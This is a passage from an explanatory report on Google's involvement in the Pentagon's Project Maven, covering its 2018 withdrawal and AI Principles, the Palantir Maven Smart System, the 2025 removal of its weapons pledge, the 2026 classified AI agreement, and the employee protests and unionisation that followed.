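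Such a tool would build on the detection and tracking Google was already working on. Once the software has followed vehicles through wide-area images of a city, it can list every vehicle that stopped at a particular address and where each came from. Laura Nolan later recalled a screen on which a user could click on a house, which is close to this description.

The published extracts don't describe Google's software choosing a target or controlling a weapon, so they don't directly contradict the claim that the work was "for non-offensive uses only". They also don't confirm Lee Fang's March report that Google was helping the military to "better target bombing strikes". But a list of the people and vehicles that visit a building is useful to someone planning a strike, and none of the terms Black described restricted how the Pentagon could use such a list.

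### What was planned and what was delivered

By the end of 2017 Google had obtained labelled images, met its future users and begun work on the software. The city tool was still a plan, and none of the reports on the emails showed that Google had finished or delivered it. The analysts from Beale were to be the "primary testers starting June 2018", but it isn't known whether they started on time.

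Maven was first used in the field in December 2017, six months before Google's software was due for user testing, so that first deployment may not have used Google's work. The December trial also used full-motion video from a small drone, whereas the images Google sent out for labelling that autumn were wide-area ones. Google could have supplied some component earlier, but the published emails and timeline contain no sign of it.

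### The Pentagon's refusal to release its records

Black's worry about the Freedom of Information Act proved unfounded. In March 2018 a reporter at The Intercept asked the Pentagon for documents on Maven's use of Google technology. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that the department had found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. In *Project Maven Air Force*, a request posted on the public-records site MuckRock, Silverman (2018) asked for all written communications with Google about the project. The Air Force closed its file within two weeks "for other reasons", and the request was rejected.

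The Pentagon told The Intercept that some of the pages contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information. It withheld every page under a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information". Lisa Hershman, the department's acting chief management officer, signed the justification in December 2018. She accepted that there was "value in the public release of this information", but wrote that any information about Maven, even in small pieces, could show an adversary the weaknesses in the Pentagon's approach to AI and endanger lives.

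The law's examples are mostly physical, such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought it "doubtful" that the Pentagon had to withhold everything in the 5,000 pages. He called the blanket exemption "the path of least resistance" because it spares an agency a detailed review. Hershman's argument is plausible for test results that would show an enemy what the software tends to miss, but much weaker for the price and length of Google's contract.

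Maven remained exempt from reporters' requests for years, and its budget is classified, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book. Without seeing the contract, nobody outside Google and the government can tell whether Greene's $9 million figure was wrong or measured something different from Black's $15 million.

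## Google's decision not to renew, and how long it lasted

At the cloud division's weekly "Weather Report" meeting on the morning of Friday 1 June 2018, Diane Greene announced that Google would let its Maven contract run out. She said the contract "ends in March of 2019" and "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

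Gizmodo broke the news and had three sources for Greene's remarks. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* reproduced Gizmodo's account, in which Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Greene does not concede in any of these reports that the employees were right about the work itself. The New York Times, in a story that Business Standard also ran, wrote that Google was hoping to head off a rebellion.

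The petition's signers had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it did not. The Intercept reported that day that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. Associated Press' *Reports* (2018) gave the expiry date as the end of 2019, almost certainly a mistake, since the same story calls it an 18-month deal.

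### The AI Principles of June 2018

Sundar Pichai published the promised AI Principles on 7 June. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, which Google called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research". A second list named four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
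- weapons, along with anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- tools for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It said it would actively look for more such work.

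The petition's second demand was that Google publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google published a narrower policy, which ruled out weapons rather than warfare technology in general, did not mention contractors, and left Google to judge its own compliance. Google also did not make the commitment permanent, promising "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

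These rules might not have excluded Maven. An executive could have argued that the principal purpose of software that finds trucks in video is to analyse video. Google said it would consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether its engineers were building something specifically for the customer. Both factors would have counted against Maven, but neither was a prohibition.

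Castelino (2018), writing for the Arms Control Association in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it was unclear whether the principles could hold Google to account or keep it out of similar programmes. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the pledge, and her campaign also pressed Google to support a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

### The handover in 2019

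As the contract was running out in 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated in an email obtained by The Intercept that Google would not renew it. But he said that another technology company would take over the work and would use Google's cloud for some of it. He described this as a "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services".

In other words, Google would rent out computers, and the new contractor would run its own software on them. Google's engineers would no longer build the detection models, but Google would still supply Maven with computing power, one of the main things such models need. Walker said the new vendor had passed Google's internal ethics review. He did not name the vendor, and he did not say which tasks would run on Google's machines or what Google would be paid. A company spokesperson only repeated parts of the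 email.

Seven years later, Katrina Manson's book revealed that Google's algorithms had been used in the field, which the leaked emails had left unclear. According to Kraus, who reviewed the book, they supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Maven had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight in Afghanistan. After the contract ended, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms while a different company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. That company may be the vendor in Walker's email, though Kraus does not make the connection.

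The Pentagon kept what Google had built for most of a year after Google left Project Maven. The review doesn't mention whether Google's algorithms contributed to any particular strike.

### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Google's decision not to renew also disrupted Drew Cukor's plan for a digital map of the battlefield. Cukor, Maven's chief, wanted an officer to be able to click on a white dot on the map, take its coordinates and target it. Google was meant to build this "kind of Google Earth for war", Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment. When it became clear that Google wouldn't, Cukor rang Palantir, a data-analysis company, and pitched the idea there.

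Manson's description closely resembles the "Google-earth-like" city tool in the leaked emails. If she is right about what Cukor intended, the customer wanted the tool for choosing targets, which is very hard to reconcile with "non-offensive uses only".

Google's exit probably sped up Palantir's involvement more than it caused it. In 2011, Cukor had helped bring Palantir's software to American forces in Afghanistan, where it had 250 users within eight weeks. Kraus writes that in 2018 he began working with several organisations, including Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, on a display platform for Maven. Palantir's prototype largely won, and became the Maven Smart System. One member of the Maven team said the project "brought Palantir back to life", because the company's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down.

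The Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Manson gave the latest public total as about 179 data feeds. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term it chose to avoid calling them targets. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day.

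Every American combatant command now has Maven, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. Maven also supported the American campaign against Iran in 2026, in which US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number of those targets that Maven helped to find is not public.

In Manson's book, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One officer's account can't show how common this is, but the academics who supported the petition had feared that human review would become like this.

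### Did Google's withdrawal cost lives?

During the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in it. A member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the effort to put AI on drone video. Others who worked on Maven make the same argument more generally. One told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" and that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that killed friendly troops in 2011.

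A Google engineer who had opposed the contract was not persuaded. "People always say it will save lives," she told Manson. "And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks her complaint, taken literally, is easy to dispute, because software can spot a civilian whom a tired analyst has missed. He accepts that nobody knows whether automation reduces civilian deaths overall, since faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes.

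The claim about Kabul is weak. Maven continued after Google left, and the team kept using Google's algorithms for a time. The strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, so other companies had time to do the work. Better detection would have helped only if the mistake in Kabul was a failure to see people. Object detection can't identify who is driving a car, which was the problem in the case of the farm labourers in Syria in 2019. The general argument is stronger than this example, but it needs evidence on civilian deaths with and without the software, and the Pentagon has published none.

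### From the deleted pledge to the classified agreement

Google began returning to defence work well before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

In February 2025, Google deleted the passage that ruled out weapons and harmful surveillance, ending a pledge that had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

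That July the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million for AI and cloud services, compared with at most $15 million for Google's share of the first Maven deal. Kelly (2025) also announced in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* that the Pentagon had cleared Google's air-gapped cloud for more kinds of classified data. Nine engineers had refused to build this sort of product in 2018. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini chatbot, in December 2025, and that Google began supplying AI agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel in March 2026.

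Google did turn down one project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. After advancing in the contest, Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was dropping out, citing a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* recounts that Bloomberg reviewed records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review. Both reasons could be true. The episode suggests that Google still refuses some weapons work, but it now decides case by case and in private, so outsiders can't tell where the limit is.

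The withdrawal became public on 28 April 2026. The same day, Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract to allow the use of its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon gets API access to Google's models. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced similar agreements with several other companies.

Under the agreement, Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) cites legal experts who say this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google has to remove any safety setting that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Google also can't see what happens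 on a classified network that isn't connected to its own.

In 2018 Google had at least claimed that its work was "for non-offensive uses only". In 2026 it dropped the claim.

The old principles might not have prevented the agreement even if Google had kept them. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so injuring people is not its "principal purpose". Google could have argued that it was selling access to a tool and that the Pentagon was responsible for its use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who fought the deal internally and then resigned, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". That is hard to accept, because Google had deleted the two exclusions that the Maven protesters cared about most.

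### The employees' letter of April 2026

On Monday 27 April, while talks were under way, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not see or stop harmful uses on classified networks, so refusing was the only safe course. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

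| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | End Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse all classified work |
| When the protest began | About five months after Google signed | Before Google signed |
| Signatures | More than 3,100 in early April, more than 4,600 by June | About 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| Google's decision | Let the contract run out | Signed on the day of the letter |

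The 2026 letter had roughly a fifth as many signatures as the petition, though more than 20 of its signers were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A third of the signers asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation. The later figure of 1,000 comes from one unnamed DeepMind researcher.

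Google defended the deal in a memo to staff, which said that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* identifies the memo's author as Walker, who had also written the 2019 email about the handover.

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven in 2018, gave Fortune several reasons why employees now have less influence. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and companies hope that AI will replace some engineers. Technology workers have also never been well organised, because employers used to treat them well. Nolan said Google also learned from Maven. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, both of which the 2018 protest had relied on, and she said "it is harder to organize internally now".

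The unnamed DeepMind researcher agreed that automation was weakening employees' position, and said many colleagues had never heard of the deal because Google had not clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed one. Fear may also have played a part. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after protests over its work for Israel, and that Pichai told the rest that "this is a business".

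Factors unrelated to employees explain some of the difference. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. In 2018 Google could leave Maven by letting a small contract expire, losing little business. In 2026 it had far more Pentagon business to lose and had just seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

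### Resignations and the union campaign

The protest continued after the deal. A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, calling the decision "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who had signed the April letter, left in October. She had worked on making power grids more efficient, and told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. The BBC found several others who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). There is no published total to compare with the dozen or so who left over Maven.

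On 5 May, DeepMind's British staff also asked Google to recognise two unions, which nobody had attempted in 2018. The Communication Workers Union said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined two weeks later but offered talks through a public mediation body. A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

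According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes. They want it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, whose result would legally bind Google. The union would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the vote was coming soon and that the organisers want a contract that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds.
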